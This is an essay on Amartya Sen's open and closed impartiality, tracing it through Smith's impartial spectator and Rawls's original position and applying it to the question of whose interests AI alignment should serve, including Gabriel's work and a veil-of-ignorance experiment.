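# Amartya Sen's open and closed impartiality, and whom AI should be aligned to

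## From Smith and Rawls to Sen's distinction, 1759 to 2009

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system act on the intended goals or values. The alignment target is the set of goals, values or people's interests that the system's makers intend it to serve. Somebody has to choose that target, and the system can affect people who did not build it, do not use it and live far from the country where it was made. Whose interests, and whose views, should set the target?

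Political philosophers have long argued over a similar question about a country's laws and institutions. Most of them want the answer to be impartial, which means judging without favour to oneself or one's own side. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished two ways a group can do this. In what he called closed impartiality, the group is fair among its own members but consults nobody else. In open impartiality, it also considers how things look to people outside. He drew the distinction in a 2002 article, "Open and Closed Impartiality", and at greater length in "Closed and Open Impartiality", chapter 6 of *The Idea of Justice* (2009). Sen was writing about justice within and between societies, so applying his distinction to AI extends it to a case he did not discuss.

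The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) sets out Bernard Gert's definition, under which a person is impartial in a certain respect, with regard to a certain group, if what she does in that respect does not depend on which members of the group gain or lose by it. A professor who has five children and sits on a hiring committee can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and impartial among the candidates for the job, and these are very different practices. Calling a decision impartial therefore leaves open which group it is impartial among. Gert's definition concerns who gains and who loses, but Sen also asked whose judgement goes into the decision.

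### Smith's impartial spectator

Sen took his answer from Adam Smith, the Scottish philosopher now better known for *The Wealth of Nations*. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759 and much revised for the sixth edition of 1790, Smith asks how people come to judge their own conduct. He argues that we cannot judge our own motives unless we step back from our "natural station" and look at them with other people's eyes. Smith thinks someone who grew up entirely alone could no more consider the merits of his own character than the beauty of his own face, because he would have no mirror. Other people's reactions provide that mirror. From them we learn to divide ourselves into one who acts and one who watches, and to ask whether a fair and uninvolved observer could go along with our motives. Smith calls this imagined observer the impartial spectator.

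Smith uses the same device for conflicts of interest. He says that the woods and mountains he sees through the little window where he writes look smaller than the room he is in, and that he corrects the error by imagining himself at a spot equally far from both. In the same way, our own small concerns seem more important to us than a stranger's large ones. A humane European who heard that an earthquake had swallowed China would sleep soundly that night, but would lie awake if he were going to lose his little finger in the morning. Yet he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million strangers to save the finger. Smith attributes the difference to conscience, "the man within", who looks at both losses from the place of a third person with no tie to either side.

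Smith knew that an imagined spectator is weak because the person imagining him supplies all his opinions. "The man within", his term for the imagined spectator, often needs a real spectator nearby to wake him up and remind him of his duty. A friend's conversation steadies us, a stranger's steadies us more, and we learn most from the observer who indulges us least. That passage is about keeping one's composure in grief and in success, so it is rather thin support for a theory of justice on its own. But Smith soon turns to politics. When two nations quarrel, he argues, only neutral nations are impartial spectators, and they are so far away that hardly anyone notices them. Each citizen wants the approval of his fellow citizens, who share his anger. "The partial spectator is at hand: the impartial one at a great distance." Smith observes that governments break treaties, and that an ambassador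 who dupes a foreign minister is applauded at home.

Distance has drawbacks too, though. AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* (2020) finds several kinds of impartial spectator in the sixth edition, from a bystander who merely has no stake in the quarrel to a God-like observer with superhuman knowledge. The ordinary bystander still has the biases of his own community, and he may be a poor judge of affairs on the other side of the world. Any real stranger we could consult would be a spectator of this ordinary kind.

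### Rawls's original position

John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971, based impartiality on an imagined agreement instead. In 1968 he and Sen taught a joint course on social justice at Harvard with the economist Kenneth Arrow, as Gilardone (2011) recounts in *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen*, and each read the other's book in manuscript. Sen dedicated *The Idea of Justice* to Rawls's memory.

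The agreement takes place in what Rawls called the original position, an imagined meeting at which the members of a society choose its principles of justice. They meet as free and equal persons behind a veil of ignorance, where no one knows her own place in society, her talents or her aims. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they still know some fundamental interests that they all share and the general facts of psychology, economics, biology and other sciences. From a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition, each looks for the one that best advances her own interests. Because no one knows whether she is rich or poor, she cannot rig the rules to favor her own position, so self-interest leads her to choose fair principles.

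Rawls held that they would choose two principles. The first guarantees everyone equal basic liberties. The second, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, requires fair equality of opportunity and allows economic inequalities only where they leave the least advantaged members of society better off than any alternative economic system would. This last condition is called the difference principle.

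Everyone behind the veil already agrees, so it is unclear why Rawls needs a contract, and his answer bears on Sen's complaint. In a passage that Sen quotes, Rawls replied that a binding vote differs from everyone happening to make the same choice, because people who know they are giving an undertaking may deliberate differently. But an undertaking needs definite people to give it, and for Rawls these are the members of one society. He asks us to treat that society as closed, meaning self-contained and without relations to any other, and its members as people "born into the society in which they lead their lives". Rawls called this "a considerable abstraction" and defended it as a way to concentrate on the main questions. He left dealings between countries to a later agreement among representatives of peoples, which he called the law of peoples.

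Sen is careful not to call Rawls himself parochial, and cites a 1991 letter in which Rawls professed "a kind of cosmopolitan view of world society". He criticizes Rawls's procedure instead. The veil of ignorance removes the influence of each member's private interests, but no step in the original position brings in anyone who might see the society's shared assumptions differently.

### What Rawls made of the spectator

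Rawls considered the impartial spectator in section 30 of *A Theory of Justice*. He first treats it as a case of the ideal observer, who judges with full information and without bias. He sees no conflict between this definition and his own theory, because such an observer might approve of exactly those social systems that satisfy the principles of the original position. But the definition can be developed in different ways, and for an alternative to the contract Rawls turns to Smith's friend David Hume rather than to Smith. The Humean spectator sympathetically imagines everybody's experiences and approves of an arrangement according to the balance of satisfactions. This makes him a classical utilitarian, someone who ranks arrangements by total satisfaction, and Rawls had already objected that utilitarians do not take the distinction between persons seriously.

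Sen calls this diagnosis "extremely odd". Smith had rejected both founding right and wrong on pleasure and pain and attempts to reduce all moral considerations to a single kind. Smith's text supports Sen on this. Smith writes that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if the poor man would gain far more than the rich man would lose. A spectator who only added up satisfactions would have to approve of that theft, at least when considering it as a single case.

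Rawls has better support for calling the spectator an ideal observer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also places Smith among the sources of ideal observer theory. Sen objects that this part of Rawls's reading leaves out Smith's purpose for the spectator, which is to make us find out how things look to other people, some of them real and some of them far away. An ideal observer with complete information could reach a verdict without consulting anyone. Rawls considered only two ways to settle what the spectator would judge, the contract and the utilitarian sum. Sen thinks the spectator needs neither and can weigh the same variety of moral and political concerns that Rawls discusses, without restricting the discussion to one society.

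### Open and closed impartiality

Sen's definitions also use the term "focal group", meaning the group whose members take part in an exercise of impartiality. Closed impartiality draws only on the judgements of the focal group's members. Open impartiality can, and in some cases must, also draw on judgements from outside the group to avoid parochial bias. Outsiders are everyone outside the focal group, whether or not its decisions affect them.

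Sen explains the contrast by comparing negotiation with arbitration. In a fair negotiation only the parties speak, because it is their agreement, whereas a fair arbitration can draw on anyone's view, and having no part in the dispute may even be an advantage. Rawls's contract resembles negotiation, and Smith's spectator resembles arbitration. Sen adds that the likeness is limited, because an arbitrator makes the decision, while he wants outsiders only to inform a judgement that the focal group still makes.

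The comparison rests on two grounds for listening to someone. A person may have a claim to be heard because she belongs to the group that decides, which Sen calls membership entitlement. Or her view may improve the judgement, whoever she is, which he calls enlightenment relevance. Both can apply to a citizen. Sen objects that the original position recognises membership entitlement but gives too little room to enlightenment relevance.

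Bréban and Gilardone (2020), in *A missing touch of Adam Smith in Amartya Sen's account*, agree with critics who find Sen's reading of Smith somewhat unfaithful. Smith's spectator is an abstract figure whom a person imagines consulting about her own conduct. Sen's spectators are real observers taking part in public discussion, and they have more in common with Smith's "man without", the actual onlooker, than with the "man within". Bréban and Gilardone do not think this defeats Sen's project, since he openly set out to extend Smith's idea. But they think he left out a useful part of Smith's theory. Smith explains, through sympathy, how the judgement of real onlookers comes to change a person's conscience, and Sen has no such account of how hearing outsiders changes a group's mind.

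Sen gives three reasons to consult outsiders, even though states make laws for their own citizens. First, people identify with others across borders, by religion, language, gender, profession or political belief, and feel real duties to them. An American feminist who wants to remedy the disadvantages of women in Sudan may act as a fellow woman or as a feminist, and her concern need not depend on the American nation's sympathy for the Sudanese one. Second, one country's actions can affect people in another, whether by force, as in the occupation of Iraq in 2003, or through trade. Third, outsiders can help a society escape local prejudice, because people with other experiences can question what everyone at home takes for granted, as Smith did with the Athenian philosophers who defended infanticide.

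These reasons do not all support the same thing. If a decision harms someone, that is a reason to count her interests, whatever the quality of her opinions. The danger of local prejudice is a reason to seek out opinions, including those of people with nothing at stake. Shared identity looks like the weakest of the three as a case for hearing anyone, since we can care about people without asking what they think. Sen presented the book at the Carnegie Council in an October 2009 talk, also called *The Idea of Justice*, and gave only two grounds for looking beyond borders: other people's interests and their perspectives.

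The person in the opening question, whom an AI system affects although she has no part in making it, does not fit neatly into this scheme. She lacks membership entitlement because she does not belong to the group that decides, and she may have nothing especially enlightening to say. Sen clearly thinks that the voices of affected people elsewhere should count "in some way", but he does not name that claim. (Earlier in the book he describes membership entitlement more loosely, as the standing of parties "directly involved", which might include her.) Smith saw little point in our being anxious about people "whom we can neither serve nor hurt". The makers of a widely used AI system can do both to many strangers, so they would not have that excuse. This applies Smith's remark to AI and is not something he or Sen wrote.

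Sen's favourite modern case shows how outsiders can inform a judgement without deciding it. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four against executing people for crimes they had committed as juveniles, after a dispute over whether foreign practice had any bearing. Justice Scalia, in the minority, objected to deferring to "like-minded foreigners". But as Sen describes the exercise, a court does not have to defer to arguments from abroad. It should examine them, and may then reject many or even all of them.

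### Verdicts without unanimity

The more people one hears, the more disagreement one should expect. Sen accepts this, and says that open impartiality would be "a hopeless move" for anyone who wanted a complete assessment of justice that resolved every decision, which he does not. In his standard example, three children quarrel over a flute. One is the only child who can play it, one has no other toys, and one made it. Impartial people who have thought hard may still disagree about who should get it, because each claim rests on a reason that survives scrutiny. The same people may well agree that slavery is unjust, or that a rich world should not tolerate famine. They can do so without any picture of a perfectly just society, and without knowing whether a top tax rate of 40 per cent is more just than one of 41.

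They share a partial ordering, a ranking that settles some comparisons and leaves others open. Sen obtains it by taking the intersection of the individual rankings, keeping only the comparisons on which they all agree. As an invented example, suppose three impartial spectators rank three options. The first ranks A above B above C, the second ranks B above A above C, and the third ranks A above C above B.

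| Comparison | Spectator 1 prefers | Spectator 2 prefers | Spectator 3 prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | Open |
| B or C | B | B | C | Open |
| A or C | A | A | A | A above C |

The three spectators all rank the options differently, and they disagree about which is best. But all three place A above C, so if the group is about to adopt C while A is available, it has a reason to stop that all three accept. A majority vote would produce the full ranking A, B, C, since A beats B and B beats C, each by two to one. Sen's method does not count votes, which fits his view of outsiders as sources of reasons rather than voters.

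The example also shows a limit of the shared ranking, which does not determine a winner. No option ranks above A or above B for every spectator, so the group could choose either without going against anything the spectators agree on. In Sen's terms, A and B are both "maximal", and neither is "best". Adding spectators will not help to choose between them, because each new ranking either leaves the intersection unchanged or makes it smaller. If a fourth spectator put C above A, the spectators would no longer agree on the ranking of any two options.

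The result therefore depends heavily on who counts as a fair and impartial spectator and on how the group treats a view once someone has voiced it. Sen allows the group to dismiss opinions from elsewhere that prove irrelevant or unpersuasive, provided it has considered them properly. If the fourth spectator's case for C fails under questioning, A still ranks above C, but if the case holds up, the comparison between them is open again.

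## Sen's three objections to closed impartiality, and the replies

Rawls's contract is meant to produce more than a partial ordering, namely a definite set of principles that every member of the society would accept. Sen objects that the contract fixes in advance who may take part. A fixed group leaves out people elsewhere whom its decisions affect (exclusionary neglect). Its decisions can change who belongs to it (inclusionary incoherence). And it may never test the prejudices that all its members share (procedural parochialism). Sen thought philosophers had discussed exclusionary neglect a good deal but had hardly noticed the other two problems.

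### Exclusionary neglect

In the original position, a country's members choose its institutions, and people abroad have no say even when those institutions affect them. Sen calls this "vexation without representation". Excluding them would be harmless only if societies were entirely separate from one another.

Rawls's remedy is the later agreement among representatives of peoples, which he developed in *The Law of Peoples* (1999) as a second original position. Together, the domestic meetings and the international one cover everyone in the world. Sen replies that each meeting is still closed, and that holding them in sequence is very different from considering everyone at once. The peoples also come to the international meeting with unequal assets and opportunities.

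His main complaint is that people affect one another across borders in ways that are not relations between nations. A transnational company chooses where to register and pay tax to suit its business. Suppose a mining company registers in one country, pays its taxes in another and pollutes a river in a third. A meeting of peoples would have to work out which of them had done the damage. The American feminist concerned about women in Sudan presents the same difficulty, because her sense of duty to them does not depend on a relation between the two nations. Sen also cites human rights. A person's right not to be tortured does not depend on her citizenship, and the duty to help her can fall on anyone who is able to.

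The philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed instead a single original position for the whole world, with everyone behind the same veil. That would deal with the mining company and the feminist, since the contract would no longer be made nation by nation. Sen calls a worldwide contract "deeply unrealistic", now or in the foreseeable future. This is a rather weak answer, because Rawls's national original position is also hypothetical, and a global thought experiment is no harder to conduct. Sen's objection is stronger when applied to carrying out a global contract, because the institutions needed to do so do not exist. He argues that open impartiality needs less, because people can already discuss justice across borders through the media, trade unions and campaigning organizations, without a world state.

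Rawls's defenders have a better reply than either of these meetings. Valentini (2010), in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, argues that Sen mistakes Rawls's reason for limiting justice to one society. Sen thinks the reason is practical, because only states have the institutions to achieve perfect justice, but Valentini says it is moral. On the Rawlsian view, demanding principles of distribution apply only among people who stand in certain relations, such as living under the same coercive institutions or cooperating to produce the goods they share. If those relations do not exist worldwide, leaving foreigners out is not an oversight. Sen would have to show either that the relations do not matter or that they cross borders.

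He could probably show the second in some cases. Valentini says that on this view our duties depend partly on how far "our agency is involved in shaping their living conditions". A country whose tariffs decide whether farmers abroad can make a living does a great deal to shape their conditions. She also agrees that those who design principles of justice should consider the voice of everyone to whom the principles apply. So the objection is stronger where countries have larger effects on people abroad, and much of the dispute is about how large those effects are.

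### Inclusionary incoherence

Suppose a society must choose between two sets of institutions. Structure A would lead to a population of 5 million, and structure B to 6 million. To make things as easy as possible for Rawls, Sen assumes that the 6 million include the same 5 million people and a million others. Who takes part in the original position?

The wrong group makes the choice in two cases. If the 6 million take part and choose A, a million of them will never exist. If the 5 million take part and choose B, another million people will live under institutions they had no part in choosing, even though the choice determined whether they would be born.

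The numbers can also come out right, as when the 5 million choose A. But the contract needs its members before the choice, and only the choice reveals who they should have been. Sen does not set out all the possibilities, but they follow from his example:

| The 5 million would choose | The 6 million would choose | Group that matches the population it produces |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 million |
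| B | B | 6 million |
| A | B | Either |
| B | A | Neither |

If both groups would make the same choice, that choice would produce exactly one of them, and it does not matter much which we start with. If the 5 million would choose A and the 6 million would choose B, each group's choice would produce that same group, and the contract gives no reason to prefer one to the other. If the preferences are reversed, each group's choice would produce the other group, so neither would turn out to be the right one to choose.

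Population policy is the most obvious source of this problem, but not the only one. Sen draws on the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that rearranging a society's institutions changes who marries and has children with whom, and therefore who is born. Adopting Rawls's difference principle would also have this effect. Pogge's global contract has the same problem, because the world's population also depends on its institutions. It avoids only the added problem of migration, which a contract for a single country would face.

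Rawls sometimes described the original position as "simply a device of representation", so perhaps it needs no real participants. Sen gives two answers. First, Rawls's representatives are the society's own members, imagined behind the veil, and his talk of people giving an undertaking suggests that they are the parties. Second, even if the representatives were not real people, they would have to represent somebody, and we would still need to know whether that was 5 million people or 6 million. Sen distinguishes this problem from the familiar difficulty of guessing what future generations would agree to, which assumes that we know which future people we mean.

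A more promising defence is that everyone behind the veil reasons alike, so groups of any size would reach the same decision. Sen had already considered this reply and thought it a misunderstanding. The veil hides from the members of one group how they differ from each other, but it does not give two different groups the same mix of interests and values. The reply works only if the number of people makes no difference to how a society could be organized and every group has the same priorities. Sen thinks a contract could meet these conditions only if it decided very little.

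But the parties in Rawls's original position at first choose only very general principles, and it is hard to see why an extra million of them would vote against equal basic liberties. The objection seems more serious for detailed choices of institutions than for Rawls's two principles, and it is probably the least damaging of the three to his theory.

Smith's spectator avoids the incoherence because he is not a party to any agreement, and the people who judge an arrangement need not be the people who will live under it. Sen admits that a spectator would still find it very difficult to judge between populations of different sizes. Using a spectator removes the inconsistency in the procedure but leaves the ethical question as hard as before.

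### Procedural parochialism

A person behind the veil can still hold every prejudice her whole society holds. Smith's example was infanticide, which the ancient Greeks permitted. The custom was so old and settled in Athens that even philosophers such as Plato and Aristotle defended it. Sen attributes their mistake to unfamiliarity with societies that managed perfectly well without the practice.

Neither Smith nor Sen gives this example, but suppose the Athenians had held an original position. No citizen would have known whether he was rich or poor, but all of them would have believed that a city needs infanticide and treated this as a general fact about society. A follower of Rawls could object that the parties are supposed to know only true general facts. They are, but the Athenians conducting the thought experiment would have to supply those facts, and they would include this belief.

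In his 2002 article, Sen suggested that a view from a distance might help in assessing the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban, the selective abortion of female foetuses in parts of Asia, and the death penalty in the United States. The last example puts a rich democracy among the societies that need correcting.

Some people do not want such correction, and closed impartiality suits them. Before the 2001 invasion, the Taliban insisted that only Islamic clerics committed to the Shariah should try Osama bin Laden. Sen points out that they did not deny in principle that the judges should be impartial. They wanted impartial judges who all shared one religious code, which is a consistent position. A contradiction arises when someone with universal aims uses a closed procedure, as Sen thinks Rawls did. Rawls wanted to treat society as closed to avoid "distracting details", and Sen asks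 whether other people's ideas and experience should count as such details.

One might object that outsiders cannot understand a society well enough to judge it. Sen replies that people who say this often confuse disagreement with a failure to understand. Two people who genuinely disagree must already understand what they are disagreeing about.

### Has Sen misdescribed Rawls?

Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for outside views when the original position is considered together with two other parts of the theory. One is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting our principles and our judgements about particular cases until they agree. The other is public reason, by which citizens justify political decisions to one another on terms that free and equal people could accept. With these in place, Elmore argues, the original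 position need not absorb the local culture's prejudices.

Sen had already conceded part of this. He wrote that reflective equilibrium is not restricted to one society, and that Rawls would have endorsed much of what Smith said about openness. His objection is that reflective equilibrium does not guarantee openness. A citizen who uses it may consider a foreign objection, but she can also complete the exercise without meeting one. An Athenian whose principles and judgements all supported infanticide would have been in equilibrium. Elmore's defence therefore shows that a follower of Rawls can be open, but Sen's complaint was that Rawls's method does not require openness. Sen does not offer much of a guarantee either, since he describes channels through which outsiders can speak but no procedure that would oblige anyone to listen.

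Valentini agrees that theorists of justice should test their views against as many opponents as possible, but asks what Sen would do with people who believe that women are inferior to men. Rawls keeps that view out of public deliberation, where he admits only reasons consistent with treating citizens as free and equal. If Sen lets it in, public reasoning will contain irreconcilable views and settle almost nothing. If he keeps it out, he has assumed moral equality from the start, as Rawls did, and is hardly more inclusive. Valentini thinks Sen must assume moral equality, since it is hard to see why else he would want to hear everyone.

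Part of the answer is that Sen lets a group hear a view and then reject it. But the group needs some standard for rejecting views, and Valentini is right that moral equality must be part of it. Otherwise one committed sexist among the spectators could remove any comparison about the treatment of women from the shared ranking. Her conclusion that Sen ends up close to Rawls is less well supported. Many foreigners accept moral equality but disagree with us about what it requires, or know from experience that a supposedly necessary practice is unnecessary. Rawls's domestic meeting excludes them, so he and Sen may still differ over who gets to speak even if they set similar limits on what people can say.

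Clare and Horn (2010) raise the practical version of this worry in *Sen and Sensibility*. They argue that open impartiality is too open to be workable, and defend a more bounded form, whatever device we use to apply it. As they read Sen, we would have to listen to everybody, even people whose views turned out to have little bearing on the subject. Bréban and Gilardone think Sen partly invited this reading, because he separated the question of whom to hear from what they are to judge. Hearing all outsiders would be hopeless if they had to help design a perfectly just society. But Sen wants them to compare particular arrangements, and he accepts an incomplete answer, which makes the task smaller. Clare and Horn still have a point, because we cannot always tell whether a view is irrelevant until we have heard it, and somebody has to decide when to stop listening.

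Critics also question whether listening achieves anything. In *Distant voices*, Fraser (2012) argues that Sen's approach has too little grounding to challenge entrenched beliefs, and may leave them side by side in "a limbo of fragile co-existence". Bréban and Gilardone report a similar criticism by Shapiro, who questions Sen's assumption that open discussion will make people more impartial when neither self-interest nor coercion pushes them to change. Bréban and Gilardone reply with the account of sympathy that Sen left out. Sen's argument as it stands gives a good reason to consult outsiders, but much less reason to expect that anyone will change their mind.

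### The spectator's own upbringing

So far the critics have defended Rawls or questioned openness. Golemboski (2018), in *The impartiality of Smith's spectator*, accepts Sen's objections to the contract but attacks his alternative, Smith's impartial spectator. If we learn to judge ourselves by seeing how our neighbours react, as Smith says, then the spectator we imagine will have our neighbours' values. He will be fairer than we are, because he has no stake in the matter, but he will still judge by local standards. Golemboski imagines a slave owner in Virginia before the Civil War who punishes a slave for refusing to work. A disinterested judge of that time and place would very likely have sided with the owner.

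He also turns the infanticide example against Sen. Smith, who was not an Athenian, could see that the practice was wrong, but the Athenians' own consciences did not help them see it. On this reading, the example shows how parochial an imagined spectator can be.

Richardson (2021), in *Adam Smith and the Problem of Parochialism*, defends Smith by pointing out that we also mix with outsiders, so our consciences can learn from them and correct local prejudice. Golemboski proposes a similar repair, but presents it as an amendment to Smith. He says a mature conscience would deliberately study other moral outlooks and draw on them when a custom itself is in question. Thunder (2020), in *Moral Parochialism and the Limits of Impartiality*, doubts that this is enough. He argues that the repaired spectator exposes how little impartiality can do against prejudice, and that we should ask what makes sound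 moral judgement possible. That seems right as far as it goes, since someone who has studied five moral outlooks still has to decide which of them is correct about slavery.

How far Golemboski's criticism applies to Sen depends on whether his spectator is the same as Smith's. If Bréban and Gilardone are right that Sen's spectators are actual people in a public discussion, most of the criticism does not apply, because a real foreigner did not grow up with our neighbours. But it still applies when Sen relies on imagination. He often writes as if imagining the view from elsewhere were a good substitute for asking, and he calls the spectator a thought experiment. If Golemboski is right, an Athenian who imagined a foreigner's opinion of infanticide would probably have imagined a foreigner who approved.

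### Real observers and imagined ones

Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, concludes that philosophers should rely much more on real observers. He thinks recent readers of Smith, including Sen, have overemphasized the imaginary spectator. Most of Smith's spectators are ordinary people watching a quarrel in which they have no stake, which Frazer calls natural impartiality. Someone with a stake must try to see the quarrel as if she had none, and Frazer calls this artificial impartiality. Rawls's veil is the best-known device for achieving it.

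Frazer argues that the parties to a conflict can never be completely impartial by nature, because without competing interests there would be no conflict. Spectators can come close, and they can use real veils of ignorance that are useless to the parties. An orchestra can audition players behind a curtain, and a journal can hide an author's name from its reviewers, but the author still knows which article is hers.

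He also expects people with a stake to judge more fairly if they can consult someone without one. His evidence is indirect. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, students about to go speed-dating more accurately predicted how much they would enjoy meeting someone when they had an acquaintance's reaction to that person than when they had a detailed personal profile. Frazer knew of no study testing whether the same holds for impartial judgement, and predicting one's own enjoyment is a rather different task from being fair to others. But we can fail at both because we imagine badly, and a real person's reaction may be a better guide than our guess in either case.

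Real observers may take a liking to one side for no good reason. Each party to a dispute also has a motive to present an ally as neutral, and it can be hard to prove that someone has no interest in the outcome. Frazer therefore keeps a role for artificial impartiality, including in the choice of whom to consult.

Frazer also names the affected outsider, whose claim Sen left unnamed. He defines anyone whose interests are at stake as a party to the conflict, and he calls a party with no active role in settling it a passive party. A foreign worker who loses her job because of another country's tariffs is a passive party to the dispute over them. She would be a poor neutral judge of those tariffs, but a neutral judge may not know how they harm her. To avoid both exclusionary neglect and procedural parochialism, a country would need to hear from both the worker and a neutral judge.

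## Whose interests an AI should serve: the arguments since 2020

The makers of an AI system, like a country setting tariffs, have reason to hear from people their decisions may harm and from people with no stake in them. A brief search found no alignment research that discusses open and closed impartiality by name, so the arguments below that apply Sen's objections to AI are inferences from his work. Researchers do use his work for other purposes. For example, *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies his theorem on individual rights and collective choice to the people whose ratings train a model.

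### Gabriel's search for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, considers what an AI could be aligned with, from a person's literal instructions to her real interests. He finds that even a system devoted to people's interests needs a rule about whether to include people not yet born, animals and other sentient creatures. A system that followed the preferences of living people would protect future people only as far as the living cared about them, and he expects the living to care less about people in the distant future. He thinks it better to say that future people matter in their own right.

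He proposes to settle such questions by finding a fair way to choose principles, rather than by finding the true moral theory. Even if someone found that theory, reasonable people would still reject it, and whoever built it into a powerful technology would be imposing it on them. He considers three ways to choose principles fairly.

One option Iason Gabriel considers is to align AI with principles that have what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. He thinks human rights are the best candidate for a worldwide consensus, because they have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But people agree more about duties not to harm others than about duties to provide for them. Gabriel is also wary of treating published codes of AI ethics as evidence of a consensus. A survey of 84 documents found that they converged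 on five principles, including transparency and privacy, but companies had produced the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented.

Another way is to ask what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance. Gabriel expects them to want safe systems and to rule out actions that benefit nobody. They might also demand that AI do the most for the least well off. If a strong version of that demand applied worldwide, no system would count as aligned until it benefited the world's poorest people.

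The last is social choice, which combines individual views by adding up preferences or by discussion and voting. Mathematical results going back to Kenneth Arrow show that no rule for adding up rankings can meet a few mild conditions all at once. Voting can make principles legitimate because people have endorsed them, but somebody must first decide who votes.

Gabriel also gives reasons why each society should not simply align AI with its own principles. A society may widely support a practice that oppresses people, and decent societies can come into conflict because they disagree about what is right. Advanced AI, like the Internet, may also be hard to divide into national versions. His point about oppressive practices is very close to Sen's worry about parochialism.

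Gabriel's later essay, *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is about justice within one society. Gabriel writes that AI systems now help decide who gets bail, welfare or a loan. He argues that this makes them part of what Rawls called the basic structure, the main institutions that distribute rights and opportunities, so Rawls's principles apply to them. Such systems need a public justification, must respect basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, and should leave the worst-off members of society as well off as possible. Gabriel refers to people as "citizens" and "members of society", and does not discuss anyone outside that society.

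One of his grounds for applying these principles could extend them to people abroad, though. Rawls thought that they govern practices with a "profound and pervasive impact" on a person's life chances, and a system sold abroad can have that impact on foreigners. Someone who shares Valentini's reading of Rawls could reply that impact is not enough without shared institutions or cooperation. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel, 2025) treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims, and objects that telling a system to be "helpful, honest and harmless" gives it too little guidance when it deals with multiple parties. But we would still need to know who can make a claim.

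### The operator and everybody else

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, complain that people often define alignment in terms of what "we" want without saying who "we" are. They distinguish direct alignment, where a system pursues its operator's goals whatever this does to others, from social alignment, where it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

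In Korinek and Balwit's example, a developer called Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network. It works, but it greatly increases political polarization, and when Mark finds out he carries on. The system has done what Mark wanted, so making it follow his goals more closely would not help. Korinek and Balwit treat the polarization as an externality, in this case a harm to people who did not agree to it, and they look to norms, laws and regulation to make operators take such harms into account.

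Social alignment resembles open impartiality, except that Korinek and Balwit would include all those affected only "to the extent that society views this as desirable". A society that did not care about foreigners could leave them out and still have socially aligned AI. Korinek and Balwit soften this by describing social alignment at several levels, from a club or a company up to the whole world. A company's system may serve its workers and shareholders well while taking business from a rival, and a country may accept that because it wants competition. The same system can therefore count as aligned at one level and misaligned at another.

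Korinek and Balwit also arrive at a partial ordering, as Sen did. They call a system socially aligned if its choices respect the comparisons on which members of a society agree, since members will not agree on how to rank every option. They expect agreement to shrink as the group grows. Even worldwide, though, they expect people to agree on avoiding human extinction, and on not building a superhuman AI that replaces all human labour without ensuring that people have enough to live on. Their ordering combines people's existing preferences, whereas Sen's spectators first expose their views to questioning from elsewhere.

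### Choosing an AI's principles behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, tested Gabriel's suggestion of a veil on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a cash bonus, with help from an AI assistant. Some of the four fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose which of two principles the assistant would follow. It could "collect as many trees as possible", which meant helping in the rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Roughly half the participants knew which field they had when they chose. The others chose behind the veil and learned their field afterwards.

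The table gives the odds that people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, divided by the odds for people who knew their field. A ratio of 1 would mean that the veil made no difference.

| Study | People recruited | What was different | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 (2.7 to 37.6) |
| 2 | 890 | Larger sample | 2.6 (1.5 to 4.5) |
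| 3 | 891 | Real-time game with moving figures | 2.2 (1.2 to 4.0) |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 (1.4 to 16.8) |
| 5 | 235 | Principles labelled only "A" and "B" | No significant effect |

Gabriel and McKee (2023) write in *How can we build human values into AI?* that the pattern appeared in all five versions, but the paper on the experiments reports no significant effect in the fifth, where participants saw bar charts of the outcomes without a description of either principle.

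The experimenters then gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would choose now. In the first three studies, people who had chosen behind the veil were more likely than those who had known their field to keep their principle when switching would have benefited them. In study 2, 66 per cent of those who had chosen to help the disadvantaged from behind the veil kept that principle against their own interest, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. In study 1, whether participants mentioned fairness in their reasons explained about 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained under 7 per cent.

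These results are fairly good evidence that the veil reduces self-interest. Frazer thought that real veils were useless to the parties in a conflict. The experimenters avoided that problem by telling people their field only after they had chosen. Nobody can do this for the actual population of a country, because people already know a good deal about their own position in it.

Every participant lived in the United Kingdom and spoke fluent English, so the whole sample shared any assumption common to British residents, and the veil left such assumptions in place. Weidinger and colleagues note that earlier veil experiments in other countries gave fairly stable results, but they also call for cross-cultural research on AI. The researchers, not the participants, chose the two principles and their wording, and the fifth study suggests that the wording partly influenced the results.

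A participant could also be placed in any of the four fields, but never outside them, and the game had no outsiders whom the harvesting could affect. In the real-time game, trees grew back five seconds after somebody harvested them, so harvesting could not affect a later generation either. The other three players were bots, though the experimenters presented them as people in every study except the fourth. In Sen's terms this was closed impartiality, with a focal group made up of the participant and three bots.

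In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), two of the researchers, Laura Weidinger and Gabriel, write that in practice everyone AI will affect should have a say in its principles. They call the study a proof of concept and add that such experiments cannot replace democratically legitimate ways of deciding.

### Sen's objections applied to alignment targets

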